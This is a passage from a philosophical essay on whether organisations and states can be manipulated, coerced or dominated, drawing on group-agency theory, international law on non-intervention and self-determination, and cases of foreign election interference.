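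In *Safety*, a firm that has long put its workers' safety first goes into involuntary administration through no fault of its own. The administrator makes the production committee vote on each measure separately and accept whatever follows from the votes, a method he has seen work well elsewhere. The committee considers cutting safety engineers' hours, delaying maintenance and raising output. Any two of these would be safe together, but all three would be dangerous. Each member votes for only two, but the votes are spread so that all three measures pass, and several workers die in an accident.

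In *Disaster*, the founders of a mining corporation give its three departments separate budgets and wide autonomy. Messages between departments travel too slowly to affect decisions made under deadline. Each department cuts costs near a dam. Together, the cuts erode the earth until the dam collapses, though no single cut is necessary or sufficient for the collapse.

*Minerals* concerns a new company whose purpose is to profit from phones. The company could avoid conflict minerals, whose sale funds violence, in one or two niche models, but it could not stay profitable if it avoided them in every phone. Its contracts and investments prevent it from becoming a different sort of company in time.

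In *Labor*, a clothing company founded to treat garment workers fairly runs at a loss for several years. Its owners each decide privately to sell their shares to the public. The company acquires a legal duty to maximise profit, fears that shareholders will abandon it if it doesn't, and ends up with sweatshops in its supply chain.

The table shows whether the agent in each case is responsible according to each principle, alongside the answer that Collins and de Haan expect many historicists to favour:

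| Is the agent responsible? | Mele | Haji and Cuypers | McKenna | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | no | no | no | no |
| Suzie | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Safety | no | no | no | yes |
| Disaster | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Minerals | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Labor | no | no | no | yes |

None of the principles matches the last column in every case. Mele's principle and Haji and Cuypers' give the wrong result when someone alters an existing organisation, and McKenna's gives the wrong result in all four cases.

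Probably nobody manipulated these organisations in the ordinary sense, though. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report in *Online manipulation* that nearly all writers take manipulators to be agents who act intentionally. Some also require a particular intention, such as getting the victim to violate a norm of belief or desire. The administrator in Safety meant to change the voting rule, but he expected good results. The owners in Labor meant to sell their shares, and the founders in Disaster just set up a company badly. Collins and de Haan can call all three cases manipulation because they follow Raz and look mainly at how the influence distorts the target's decisions. Their cases are better evidence about how an organisation's history affects its responsibility than about manipulation by somebody trying to take it over.

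The law in Labor is also simpler than real law. The United States Supreme Court said in 2014, in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. A real clothing company would probably have had more room to refuse, so it would be easier to blame, and the share sale would look less like a takeover of its values.

### Three ways to respond

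Collins and de Haan present the table as a trilemma. One can deny that the organisations are responsible, give up historicism, or revise it.

Someone who denies that the organisations are responsible can instead blame individuals, such as the administrator, the founders or the shareholders. But we can easily fill in the stories so that no individual could have foreseen the outcome or reasonably been asked to prevent it. Nobody would then bear any responsibility for the deaths, or nobody would bear enough. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that recognising organisations as responsible in their own right may let us avoid some of these "responsibility gaps". But de Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, points out that an organisation can destroy its own capacity for moral agency, which exempts it from responsibility and reopens the gap.

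Collins and de Haan also point out that people do hold organisations responsible in cases like these, and they think philosophy should overturn such practices only as a last resort. This argument is weaker than it looks, because much of the practice concerns who should pay. The law often makes an employer compensate people whom an employee negligently injures at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The firm in Safety might owe the workers' families money on similar grounds without being to blame.

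Giving up historicism means accepting that agents can be responsible for acts that flow from a character they didn't choose. People already accept this to some extent. Robert Hartman imagines two citizens who pass a beggar. The one with the good upbringing helps and the other does not, and many people praise the helper although she was lucky in how she was raised. Accepting it fully means that Beth is responsible for acts that flow from the character her brainwashers gave her. Taylor Cyr tries to make this easier to accept by saying that she is responsible only to a very small degree at first, and more as she gets opportunities to change herself. But then an organisation that acts on the day it is tampered with is no more responsible than Beth is on the day after her brainwashing. Collins and de Haan suspect that many historicists will find this too lenient on the organisation.

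They prefer to revise historicism, and propose two conditions under which an agent's history excuses it.

### Guarding against manipulation

Their Guarding Principle excuses an agent for an action that manipulation directly caused, if the agent had done everything it could reasonably have been expected to do to avoid manipulation. The principle applies to both people and organisations, but they have to do very different amounts to satisfy it. What an agent should have done depends on the setting, its evidence that someone might try to manipulate it, the means used, and its evidence about which parts of itself are vulnerable. Beth had no reason to expect brainwashing at a university, and could hardly have prepared for it even if she had.

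An organisation's position is different because it consists of other agents, who have their own interests and daily access to its workings. Collins and de Haan call manipulation part of life for organisations. But organisations can also prepare for it in ways that a person can't. The firm in Safety knew that costly ethical commitments come under pressure in business, and it could have written worker safety into its constitution so that no committee could override it. Manipulation of some kind was likely, and the firm didn't need to foresee an administrator with a favourite voting method to guard against it.

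By this standard the transport ministry did badly. Port licences are valuable, so it should have expected bidders to try to influence its advisers. It could have required the consultant to declare who paid him, or obtained the accident figures itself. It therefore remains responsible for the licence if dockworkers get hurt, unless it took such precautions and the consultant got around them. But this responsibility does not settle whether the consultant wronged the ministry, since a householder who leaves the back door open can still be burgled.

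### How much was left to decide

The Manipulation Principle excuses an agent if manipulation bypassed its deliberation, imposed procedures, structures or ends on it, and thereby determined how it performed the action. Collins and de Haan argue that in all four cases the organisation still had choices to make. After the share sale, for example, the clothing company still had to choose its factories and decide how much to pay them. Organisations usually make such choices explicitly, through formal procedures, so they deliberate between the manipulation and the act. The more the manipulation determined how the organisation acted, the less responsible the organisation is. On this view, unlike Cyr's, responsibility depends on how much discretion the agent had, regardless of whether it had time to reverse the change.

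But Beth has discretion too. After the brainwashing she still chooses which papers to write, and presumably plans them with care. Collins and de Haan say that her manipulation was too complete for this to count, but in Mele's story the brainwashers replaced her values and left her ability to plan intact. The Guarding Principle doesn't clearly excuse her, since it excuses an agent only when manipulation directly caused the act. If choosing among suppliers makes the founders' influence on the phone company indirect, choosing among topics should make the dean's influence on Beth indirect as well. We also can't distinguish the two cases by saying that the phone company failed to guard itself, because it did not exist when its founders fixed its purpose.

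A better way to separate them may be to ask what the manipulation left intact. The brainwashers removed every value that might have led Beth to object to her new life. In Safety, the administrator changed one committee's voting rule. The firm still had safety engineers, a reporting system and a long-standing commitment to its workers, any of which might have stopped the plan. Collins and de Haan make a similar point when they allow that an organisation is not responsible if somebody alters every aspect of its procedures, structure and ends at once. On this view, a manipulated organisation would usually stay responsible because manipulation usually changes only part of it. It would lose responsibility as the manipulation spread to the offices that could have detected it.

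The Manipulation Principle does not apply to the port briefing, because the briefing imposed no rule, structure or aim on the ministry. A deceived agent has the more familiar excuse that it didn't know, which fails if it ought to have found out. Accounts of implanted values are needed only for the rarer cases in which someone changes how a group decides or its purpose.

### Who is inside the group?

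Even in those cases, comparing groups to people is awkward. Parents influence a child but can't install its values directly, whereas every organisation gets its first rules and aims from somebody else. If imposing such features on an agent that had no say were enough for manipulation, every organisation would be manipulated when it was founded, and the word would no longer distinguish a hijacked ministry from a well-founded one. Collins and de Haan suggest measuring manipulation partly by how far the resulting behaviour departs from the target's "baseline", but a new organisation doesn't have one.

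Besides, a group thinks through its members' influence on one another. When one panel member persuades another that the safety plan is adequate, their conversation is part of the ministry's deliberation, not an outside force acting on it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes faculty meetings in which everyone is expected to announce their vote before the secret ballot, so that the department can reach a consensus. Nobody needs to orchestrate this. She thinks the practice compromises the members' autonomy because it makes dissent harder, even if it is sometimes justified. But it may simply be how the department makes up its mind. An influence can therefore be manipulative towards a member but not towards the group.

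It can be hard to tell whether an influence comes from outside a group, because a membership list may not show where the group ends. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, notes that a business needs customers as an animal needs food, but that neither the customers nor the food are part of the agent. He proposes that a group agent consists of processes that produce and sustain the whole, and that the whole runs down if any of them stops. The group's boundary then depends on how the group works rather than on who is listed as a member. Suppose a foreign government writes a small political party's programme, trains its organisers and pays its rent, and the party would collapse without this help. On Lewis-Martin's account, the foreign government's work may have become part of the party, so it would not count as hijacking by an outsider.

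Philosophers also disagree about how members relate to a group. Berrutti Bartesaghi (2026), in *Constituted Group Agents*, criticises a view of Collins's on which members are literally parts of the group. Parthood is normally transitive, so if a minister's heart is part of the minister, and the minister is part of the ministry, the heart is part of the ministry, which seems wrong. Berrutti Bartesaghi argues that members constitute a group without being parts of it. In their joint paper, Collins and de Haan likewise compare an organisation to a statue made of clay. But neither parthood nor constitution determines which influences are internal to the group, because the same civil servant can vote on a licence and also leak the papers to a bidder. We therefore have to classify individual acts, rather than people, as internal or external.

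### Can the group's own rules draw the line?

Collins and de Haan draw the line by authorisation. What an owner or employee does belongs to the company only if the company's decision procedures and roles authorise it. The owners in Labor sold their shares as private individuals without consulting the company, so they acted on it "from the outside", as the dean acted on Beth. This fits the role Pettit gives to an authorised spokesperson. It also explains why the civil servant's vote belongs to the ministry but the leak does not.

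However, authorisation can mean two things. The rules may make an act count as the group's own, or they may merely permit it. A company's articles normally let owners sell their shares, but the sale is not something the company does. The two questions come apart in both directions:

| | The rules permit the influence | The rules do not permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts in an official role | the panel votes on the licence | a bribed chair fixes the order of votes |
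| Someone acts from outside | owners sell shares; parliament rewrites a ministry's statute | a bidder diverts accident reports |

Collins and de Haan's test distinguishes the top row from the bottom one, but hijacking seems to belong in the right-hand column, which the test does not identify. The test groups the share sale with the diverted reports, even though the owners were entitled to sell. The bribed chair, by contrast, is exercising a power that belongs to the office, so the chair's order of votes may count as the ministry's own under the test.

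We can handle the chair's case by looking at what the power is for. Greenspan observes that we sometimes give others control over our choices, but they can exceed what we handed over. Her example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens' song. If the crew takes the opportunity to mutiny, it uses power he gave it to violate his autonomy. The ministry gave its chair control of the agenda to get through its business, not so that the chair could sell the result. The consultant's role authorised him to summarise the evidence, and he used that role to hide some of it. Courts apply a similar idea when they strike down an official's decision because the official used a lawful power for an improper purpose. This makes the line less clear, since people can disagree in good faith about what a power is for, but they seldom do in cases of bribery.

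Authorisation helps least when somebody has tampered with the rules themselves. Suppose the shipping firm secretly got the ministry's voting rule changed last year, and the panel has followed the new rule ever since. Every licence it grants is authorised. Collins and de Haan accept this result because they hold that imposed features become the organisation's own as soon as they are in place. That view is reasonable for deciding whom a dockworker can sue, but it is useless as a test of whether someone has taken over the ministry, because a hijacker could pass the test by rewriting the rules before using them.

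One could look further back and adapt Haji and Cuypers' principle. A group's founding rules would count as its own, and a later rule would count if the group adopted it, without manipulation, under rules that were already its own. The firm's voting rule fails this test, and so does any decision that depends on it. But a single failure disqualifies everything that depends on it, and many respectable institutions have such a failure in their past. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, allowed amendments only if every state legislature agreed. The present constitution took effect under its own, easier condition, ratification by conventions in nine of the thirteen states. One can reply that a new agent was founded in 1788, with founding rules of its own, but someone who hijacked the ministry could also claim to have founded a new agent.

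It seems more sensible to let a group make an imposed rule its own afterwards, provided it has a real chance to reject the rule. If the ministry discovers what the firm did, reviews the voting rule with accurate information and keeps it because it works well, the rule's origin no longer matters much. But suppose the firm's change also gave its nominee a veto over further rule changes. The ministry might then confirm the rule every year, but this would be no evidence that it would have kept the rule if it had been free to drop it. To find that out, someone would have to ask the ministry's members, or the parliament that set it up, under a procedure the firm did not control.

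## Can a state be coerced in the sense in which a person can?

The neighbouring state threatened to close its rail link unless the shipping firm got the port licence. This made the ministry's options worse but left its procedures alone. We would call this coercion if someone did it to a person, and international lawyers use the same word for states. Much of the law on foreign interference depends on the concept of coercion, even though the cases that worry governments most, such as leaked emails and forged news stories, often involve no threat.

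### Nozick's conditions

Most recent philosophical work on coercion starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his account to six conditions. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A by doing something that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A.
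4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make P's response less likely.

In the port case, Q is the ministry and A is the act of refusing the licence. Most of the conditions apply fairly easily to a group agent. The neighbour can write to the ministry, and losing the rail link would damage the ministry's aims. The ministry finds the threat credible, even without feeling fear, if the panel accepts that the neighbour would carry it out.

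The sixth condition is harder to apply, because members can vote the same way for different reasons. Suppose member 1 votes for the licence because she likes the firm's plan, member 2 votes for it only to save the rail link, and member 3 votes against. The licence passes by two votes to one and would have failed without the threat, but the written decision mentions only the quality of the plan. If the ministry's reasons are the ones it records, the threat did not coerce it. It seems better to count the motives of the members whose votes were needed, since otherwise a ministry could avoid counting as coerced by leaving the threat out of its written decision.

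Nozick's fifth condition makes success part of the definition of coercion. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies banned flights to Qatar, disrupted its trade and presented thirteen demands, including that it close the television network Al Jazeera. Qatar held out until they gave up, so by Nozick's definition they did not coerce it. Some philosophers would say that the blockade was coercive even though it failed to coerce Qatar. Lawyers also have a practical reason to count failed attempts as coercion. Caroline Krass argued, when she was general counsel of the US Department of Defense, that otherwise a state that resisted successfully would lose its legal complaint.

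Nozick also leaves out direct force. If P locks Q in a cell, Q doesn't choose to stay there, so there is no choice for P to influence. Older writers counted direct force as coercion. Thomas Aquinas described coercion as one agent forcing another so that he cannot do the contrary, and as late as 1966 the philosopher J. R. Lucas called imprisonment the "paradigm form" of coercion.

### Worse off than what?

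Threats and offers can have the same structure. A robber will spare you if you hand over your money, and a travel agent will send you on holiday if you hand over your money. The usual way to tell them apart is to ask whether refusing would leave you worse off than some baseline. If you refuse the robber, you get hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their money, whereas if you refuse the travel agent, you stay at home.

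Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if it is what ought to happen. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

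Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard work on the subject, uses the moral baseline throughout. In his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means the proposer would violate her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The two baselines often differ for states, because states do much for one another that they don't owe. Suppose a rich state has paid for a poor state's hospitals for twenty years and now says it will stop unless the poor state supports it at the United Nations. Compared with past practice, this is a threat. But if the rich state never had a duty to pay, it is arguably an offer to go on paying.

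An agreement can settle the moral baseline. In 1995 Greece promised not to block its northern neighbour from international organisations if it joined under a provisional name. Greece later kept the country out of NATO for years because it objected to the name Macedonia, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken its promise. A state has no general right to join an alliance, so without the promise this could have passed for hard bargaining. Because of the promise, the neighbour was worse off than it was entitled to be, though it had lost nothing it previously had.

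Courts do not always use the moral baseline. Jens David Ohlin, in *Did Russian Cyber-Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, discusses a case in which the coerced parties were US state governments. Congress had told them to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their federal Medicaid money. The US Supreme Court found this coercive in 2012, although Congress had no duty to give the states any money. Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head" because the money made up about a tenth of a state's budget. In 1987 the Court had allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The cases differed in how much the states could afford to lose. To call the Medicaid threat coercive on Wertheimer's account, one would also have to argue that the states were entitled to the money.

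### Threatening an official

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) distinguishes between coercing a state and coercing its representative. A treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force against another in violation of the United Nations Charter. A state's consent also has no legal effect if someone obtained it through acts or threats against the person who gave it, even if the threats did not involve violence.

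The Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, faced both kinds of pressure in Berlin in March 1939, when he signed a declaration placing the Czech people under German protection. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, which was a threat to the state. But the Germans also pressured Hácha himself, an elderly man in poor health, who collapsed during the night and signed after Hitler's doctor had revived him.

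A foreign agent can coerce an official without coercing the state when only the official has something to lose. Suppose the agent threatens to publish a minister's love letters unless she signs a fishing treaty, and she signs. Nozick's conditions are true of the minister but not of the state. Nobody has threatened to harm the state if it refuses, and its options are as good as before. But, as with the port panel's blackmailed chair, the agent has taken control of the state's decision by coercing the minister. If the treaty also needs parliament's approval, parliament may still block it after examining it properly.

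A threat to an individual, whether or not they are an official, also coerces the state if the state knows about it and gives in partly to prevent the harm. In December 2018 China detained two Canadians after Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. If China detained them to secure her release, as Canada believed, it was putting pressure on Canada by harming people Canada aims to protect. If China had secretly threatened the judge in her extradition case, it might have coerced the judge, but Canada could not have responded to a threat it didn't know about.

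The Vienna Convention also covers influence without threats. A state can withdraw its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state obtained that consent by fraud or by bribing its representative. Treaty law thus recognises that deception can undermine a state's consent. The general rule against intervention does not address deception separately, so lawyers have to ask whether a deception was coercive.

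### The rule against intervention

The International Court of Justice set out that rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court said that no state may use coercion to intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy, and it called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. It found that American support for the contras broke the rule, and that even giving them money was intervention, though not a use of force.

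Nicaragua had also complained that the United States suspended aid, cut its sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not regard these measures as a breach, but it didn't explain why, and it never defined coercion.

The rule needs a test like this because states try to influence one another all the time. A rule against all foreign influence would forbid ordinary diplomacy, while a rule against force alone would add nothing to the existing ban on force. Ohlin points out that nobody thinks it is illegal for the Voice of America to broadcast abroad. It would also have been legal for Vladimir Putin to go on Russian state television in 2016 and urge Americans to vote for Donald Trump.

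But the test may permit too much interference. In a note for the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Wu discusses "paternalistic interference", in which one state claims to act for another's good and neither uses nor threatens force. Wu argues that such interference can still harm the target, partly because a state can hide its own interests behind lofty aims, and that international law should sometimes prohibit it.

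The international lawyer Marko Milanovic sees another problem. The rule has no exceptions, so a government that thinks sanctions are sometimes justified has to argue that they aren't coercive. He would rather admit that many sanctions coerce, and ask whether the target was entitled to decide the matter freely. Sanctions meant to make Russia end its invasion of Ukraine may well coerce Russia, but they do not break the rule, because Russia has no right to invade.

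### Extortion and loss of control

Milanovic argues that "coercion" covers two things in this area of law. In one, which he calls extortion, a state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other state refuses. This is close to Nozick's account, except that the threat need not succeed. Extortion works by changing how much harm the target expects from each choice, so the target must know about the threat. The threat can be a bluff, as long as the target reasonably believes it.

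Lawyers disagree about how bad the threatened harm must be to count as coercion. On the narrowest view, only force and a few other agreed examples count, such as support for rebels. A broader view includes any threat to violate the target's legal rights, a standard close to Wertheimer's moral baseline. Milanovic would also include lawful measures if they are severe enough, so cutting off aid to a dependent state might qualify. The European Union's anti-coercion regulation, in force since December 2023, covers trade and investment measures that a foreign country uses to interfere in the legitimate choices of the Union or a member state.

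A disputed case in Pakistan might be an example of extortion. In 2022 its parliament removed the prime minister, Imran Khan, in a vote of no confidence. Chodl (2025), in *The Principle of Non Intervention*, blames American diplomats for triggering the vote and argues that the United States may have broken the rule against intervention. The United States has denied being behind the vote. The diplomats did not coerce Pakistan if they merely said they disliked Khan, but they did threaten the state if they said it would suffer for keeping him, even though its parliament then voted under its own rules.

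Milanovic's other form of coercion is taking away a state's control over something it is entitled to decide. This requires no demand or threat, and the victim may never find out. It resembles the older idea of coercion that included imprisonment. Milanovic's main evidence is that lawyers have long treated funding rebels as coercive without asking what the funder demanded. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also described coercion as depriving a state of control or imposing an outcome on it.

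This second form could cover many cases. Suppose a state plants malicious software in another's military computers, and the software accidentally spreads to the election commission and disrupts a vote. Milanovic thinks the law has not settled whether this is coercion, but he favours requiring an intention to take away control. Without that requirement, a state whose factories polluted a neighbour's rivers might count as coercing the neighbour, which would have to respond. He also counts failed attempts as coercion, such as paying officers to stage a coup that somebody exposes in time.

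### Altered votes, leaked emails and false stories

Milanovic's two forms of coercion give different answers about foreign interference in elections:

| What the foreign state does | Is it extortion? | Does it take away control? |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly changes the vote count | No, because it demands nothing | Yes |
| Steals and publishes a party's emails | Only if it threatened to do so unless someone met a demand | Doubtful |
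| Spreads false stories through fake local accounts | No, unless it also makes a threat | Disputed |

The clearest case of hijacking is changing the vote count, so that the voters choose one candidate and the state installs another. This also deceives the state, because its election commission accepts a false total, and the operation works best if nobody finds out.

Leaked emails are a harder case, because officials still count the votes correctly and the emails may be genuine. In January 2017 US intelligence agencies reported that the Russian government had hacked the Democratic National Committee and passed its emails to WikiLeaks, while paid commentators supported the campaign online. The Russians did not release Republican emails on the same scale. Ohlin tries to find a threat in this operation. Perhaps Russia meant voters to understand that it would cooperate more with Trump as president,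 or perhaps it leaked the emails to punish Hillary Clinton for her policy towards Russia. But it is unclear that Russia conveyed such a threat to anyone. Ohlin concludes that the operation was clearly corrosive to democracy but may not have been coercive.

He also considers the rule against usurping another state's governmental functions, which does not require coercion. Holding an election is such a function. But the Russians published information instead of changing or deleting it, and there was no public evidence that they had tampered with the vote count.

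Milanovic accepts that false stories could in principle severely reduce a state's control over its political system, though their effects are hard to measure. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, goes further and argues that disinformation is coercion when it is meant to manipulate a population's views or paralyse policy. Wheatley's view lets lawyers use an existing rule, but it also makes coercion hard to distinguish from manipulation. Deceived voters still have all their options, and the state can carry out whatever they decide, but deception damages how they make up their minds, which is what Raz called manipulation.

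By 2022, governments had not agreed on which kinds of election interference count as prohibited intervention. Philipp Rothkirch surveyed their statements for Völkerrechtsblog's *Foreign Election Interference* (2022). Most of these governments, including those of Australia, Canada, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, cited only changing the count or disrupting the vote as examples. Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand hinted that disinformation might count too. Norway condemned hacking and leaking, and Iran said it was illegal to engineer public opinion before an election.

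### Self-determination

Ohlin's solution is to treat the people, rather than the state, as the victim. He argues that international lawyers use "sovereignty" for a state's control of its territory and affairs, whereas in politics the word often refers to a people's will, which its government is supposed to represent. The closest legal concept to the political one is self-determination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that all peoples have this right and may "freely determine their political status". In Ohlin's view, Russia violated this right by replacing the will of the American people with its own. This argument does not require coercion. (Whether self-determination also has moral value is a separate question.)

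One objection is that nobody can know what a people wants before it votes. Ohlin replies that we can ask what would have happened without the interference, and he thinks the election would have gone quite differently. This reply is weak because the intelligence agencies did not assess whether Russia had affected the result. A different result would not by itself prove that anything was wrong either, since a lawful television debate can also change who wins. The same voters' preferences can also produce different winners under different voting rules, so there may be no single popular will for the election to measure. Ohlin's case would be stronger if the right protected how a people decides, regardless of what it would otherwise have decided.

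Another objection is that the United States has interfered in foreign elections. Ohlin answers that frequent violations of a rule don't make violating it lawful. He also wants to treat interference in a democratic election differently from interference in a dictatorship, since the latter might help people govern themselves. That distinction raises the question of when electoral interference is justified, which his definition of the right to self-determination doesn't answer. In *The Promise of Self-Determination*, Ohlin (2020) adds two objections to his list: states have seldom invoked self-determination against electoral interference, and the right might not bind a state acting outside its own territory.

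Rothkirch tries to answer both objections by relying on treaty text rather than on what states usually do. The right to self-determination also appears in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Michael Schmitt, who edited an influential manual on international law and cyber operations, had objected that this right does not apply to a people made up of all the citizens of a state. Rothkirch replies that the covenants give the right to "all peoples", and that their drafting history shows they were not meant only for colonies. Each covenant also requires states to respect the right, without limiting this duty to their own territory.

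Rothkirch argues that a foreign state violates the right to self-determination if it spreads disinformation in the context of an election. According to Rothkirch, the drafters understood "freely" to exclude interference by other peoples or nations. The UN's Human Rights Committee has also said that voters should be able to form opinions without "manipulative interference of any kind".

But the Committee was interpreting an individual's right to vote. A foreign agent who deceives one voter interferes with how that voter forms an opinion, but hardly takes over a people's decision. Abhijeet Shrivastava's reply to Rothkirch, *Tackling Foreign Election Interference Through Self-Determination* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023), raises a related problem. Without some threshold, a single misleading Facebook post by a foreign official could violate the right to self-determination. To set that threshold, Shrivastava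 would consider a campaign's scale, duration, content and social context.

This threshold would be difficult to apply because researchers disagree about whether the 2016 campaign changed anyone's opinions. A lawyer defending the campaign could also argue that ordinary disinformation is much milder than the things the right to hold opinions has usually been thought to protect against, such as brainwashing and mind-altering drugs. Shrivastava therefore wants states to agree that certain large, coordinated and deceptive operations are wrongful because of their potential effects, without requiring proof that those effects occurred.

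He also thinks that courts could interpret the unwritten, customary right to self-determination in the same way, and that this interpretation would bind states that have not joined the covenants. He wants courts to pay more attention to poorer countries, many of which have long experience of foreign meddling. Several UN resolutions that linked non-intervention and self-determination to election disinformation passed despite objections from powerful Western states.

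### Domination

A state can lose some control over its decisions without anyone threatening or deceiving it. For much of the Cold War, Finnish politicians and newspapers avoided criticising the Soviet Union, often without anyone in Moscow asking them to, because they knew what their neighbour could do. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit says one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does so. He counts manipulation, including deception and control of the agenda, as interference.

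Litalien (2020), in *Group Agency, Interference and Domination*, extends this account to groups. An agent must be able to form intentions and carry them out. Interference stops an agent from carrying out its intentions, but domination can also stop it from forming some of them. A group can believe that a stronger party might punish it and take this into account when it decides what to do, even though it doesn't feel afraid.

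Litalien gives the example of the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's. In 2019, the UK's competition authority blocked its merger with a rival, Asda. This was interference but not domination, because the authority had to give reasons and the companies could challenge its decision. If the authority could have blocked any deal on a whim, Sainsbury's would have had to plan its business to avoid provoking it, even if it never blocked anything.

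On this account, a set of people who don't make decisions together cannot be dominated as a group. Factory workers may all be vulnerable to their employers, but unless they organise, they have no collective decisions for anyone to constrain. The same may be true of a people considered apart from its institutions, which makes it hard to describe the victim of the 2016 operation as a dominated group. Litalien argues that Indigenous peoples in Canada are group agents, and that dominating them is wrong because of what it does to their members.

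Pettit applied the idea to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). He argued that states which properly represent their people should be free from domination by other states and by international and multinational bodies. A despot's government has no such claim, because it dominates its own people, and Pettit's aim for those people is a state that represents them.

Domination covers cases that the coercion test misses. Suppose the rich state that pays for the poor state's hospitals never makes a demand or a threat, but the poor state always votes with it to be safe. The poor state's foreign policy is then not entirely its own. Similarly, if a ministry must get all its accident figures from one consultant and can neither check his work nor dismiss him, it is in his power even if he is honest.

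The baseline problem remains, though, because we still have to decide what the poor state was entitled to expect. The rich state dominates the poor one only if stopping the payments would count as interference. If stopping them would merely end a gift, there may be no domination either.

Domination may also be too broad a standard. The United States could badly damage Canada's economy, so it arguably dominates Canada however well it behaves. Any government with competent hackers, including those of many small states, may have some power over elections in other countries. Republicans can reply that domination comes in degrees, and that one state can dominate another without having done anything to it. The stronger state's power becomes less arbitrary if courts and treaties constrain it, or if weaker states can resist it together. Domination is therefore useful for working out what protections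 weaker states need, though it is a poor test of whether a state broke the law in a particular case.

Even those protections have a drawback. The neighbouring state that owns the rail link can close it whenever it likes, and the transport ministry has to plan around that. Freeing the ministry from this power would limit the neighbouring state's control over its own railway.

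## Is the loss of collective decision-making a harm of its own?

Whether it is fair to restrict the neighbouring state for the ministry's sake depends partly on what a ministry loses when someone else controls its decisions and whether that loss matters apart from its effects on people.

### Harms, wrongs and three takeovers

A harm sets back someone's interests, and a wrong violates a claim that someone has on others. A baker who loses customers to a better baker is harmed but not wronged. A burglar who naps in an empty house and leaves no trace wrongs the owner, though it is hard to say what harm he does.

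In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener connect harms and wrongs through the interest theory of claims. On this theory, one person has a claim on another to do something if and only if she has a legitimate interest in his doing it that is weighty enough to give him a duty to do it. An interest is anything that would make her life go better. It is legitimate if having it breaks no independent moral rule, which excludes a sadist's interest in other people's pain. It is weighty enough only if it greatly outweighs the opposing legitimate interests. If the theory is right, the burglar must have set back some interest of the owner's after all, perhaps an interest in deciding who enters his house. Someone who thinks a hijacker wrongs a ministry without making anybody poorer or less safe has to find a similar interest.

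Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, distinguishes whether a group's right is irreducible from whether it is fundamental. A right is irreducible if it is not just a collection of the members' rights. A corporation's right to buy property is plausibly irreducible, since it stays with the company as shareholders come and go. A right is fundamental if its justification does not appeal to anyone else's rights or interests. The corporation's property right may not be fundamental, because it may be justified by its usefulness to people. Similarly, the ministry could have a claim against the consultant that is not just a collection of its officials' claims, even if the only reason to respect that claim is the good of human beings.

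Three versions of the port story help to test these ideas.

- In *Better Port*, the panel is about to license a firm with a dangerous record. A retired harbour master forges some figures in the briefing, and the panel picks a safer firm instead. Fewer dockworkers get hurt and port fees fall.
- In *Same Result*, the consultant hides the firm's accident record, but he needn't have bothered. The panel would have read the record, worried about it, and licensed the firm on the same terms, because no other bidder could afford to dredge the harbour.
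- In *Bought Chair*, the panel's preferences form a cycle, and the firm pays the chair to hold the votes in the order that gives it the lease. The members have accurate papers and know about the payment, but they can't dismiss the chair or change the order.

### If only individuals' interests count

List and Pettit, who did much to establish that groups are agents, do not think that groups matter for their own sake. Collins reports that they assume groups lack whatever makes human beings distinctively valuable, such as the right kind of sentience (the capacity to feel). They also hold that nothing is good unless it is good for some sentient being. Briggs (2012) notes in *The normative standing of group agents* that List and Pettit still want the law to give groups rights, though more limited ones than people's.

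Hess (2013) argues in *If You Tickle Us* that corporations can have moral obligations without having the rights of persons. In a passage that Collins quotes, Hess says we protect people's property, bodies and decisions because people can have painful and pleasant experiences. Without that vulnerability, she thinks, it wouldn't really matter whether anyone respected a person's decisions. By this reasoning, nobody has to respect a ministry's decisions for the ministry's sake.

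Hess also warns against assuming that whatever harms an organisation harms the people in it. When Mitt Romney said in 2011 that "corporations are people", he meant that everything a corporation earns ultimately goes to people, so taxing corporations means taxing people. Hess calls this kind of inference a fallacy. An individualist who condemns the takeover of a ministry therefore has to say who loses what, because it isn't enough to point out that a ministry consists of people.

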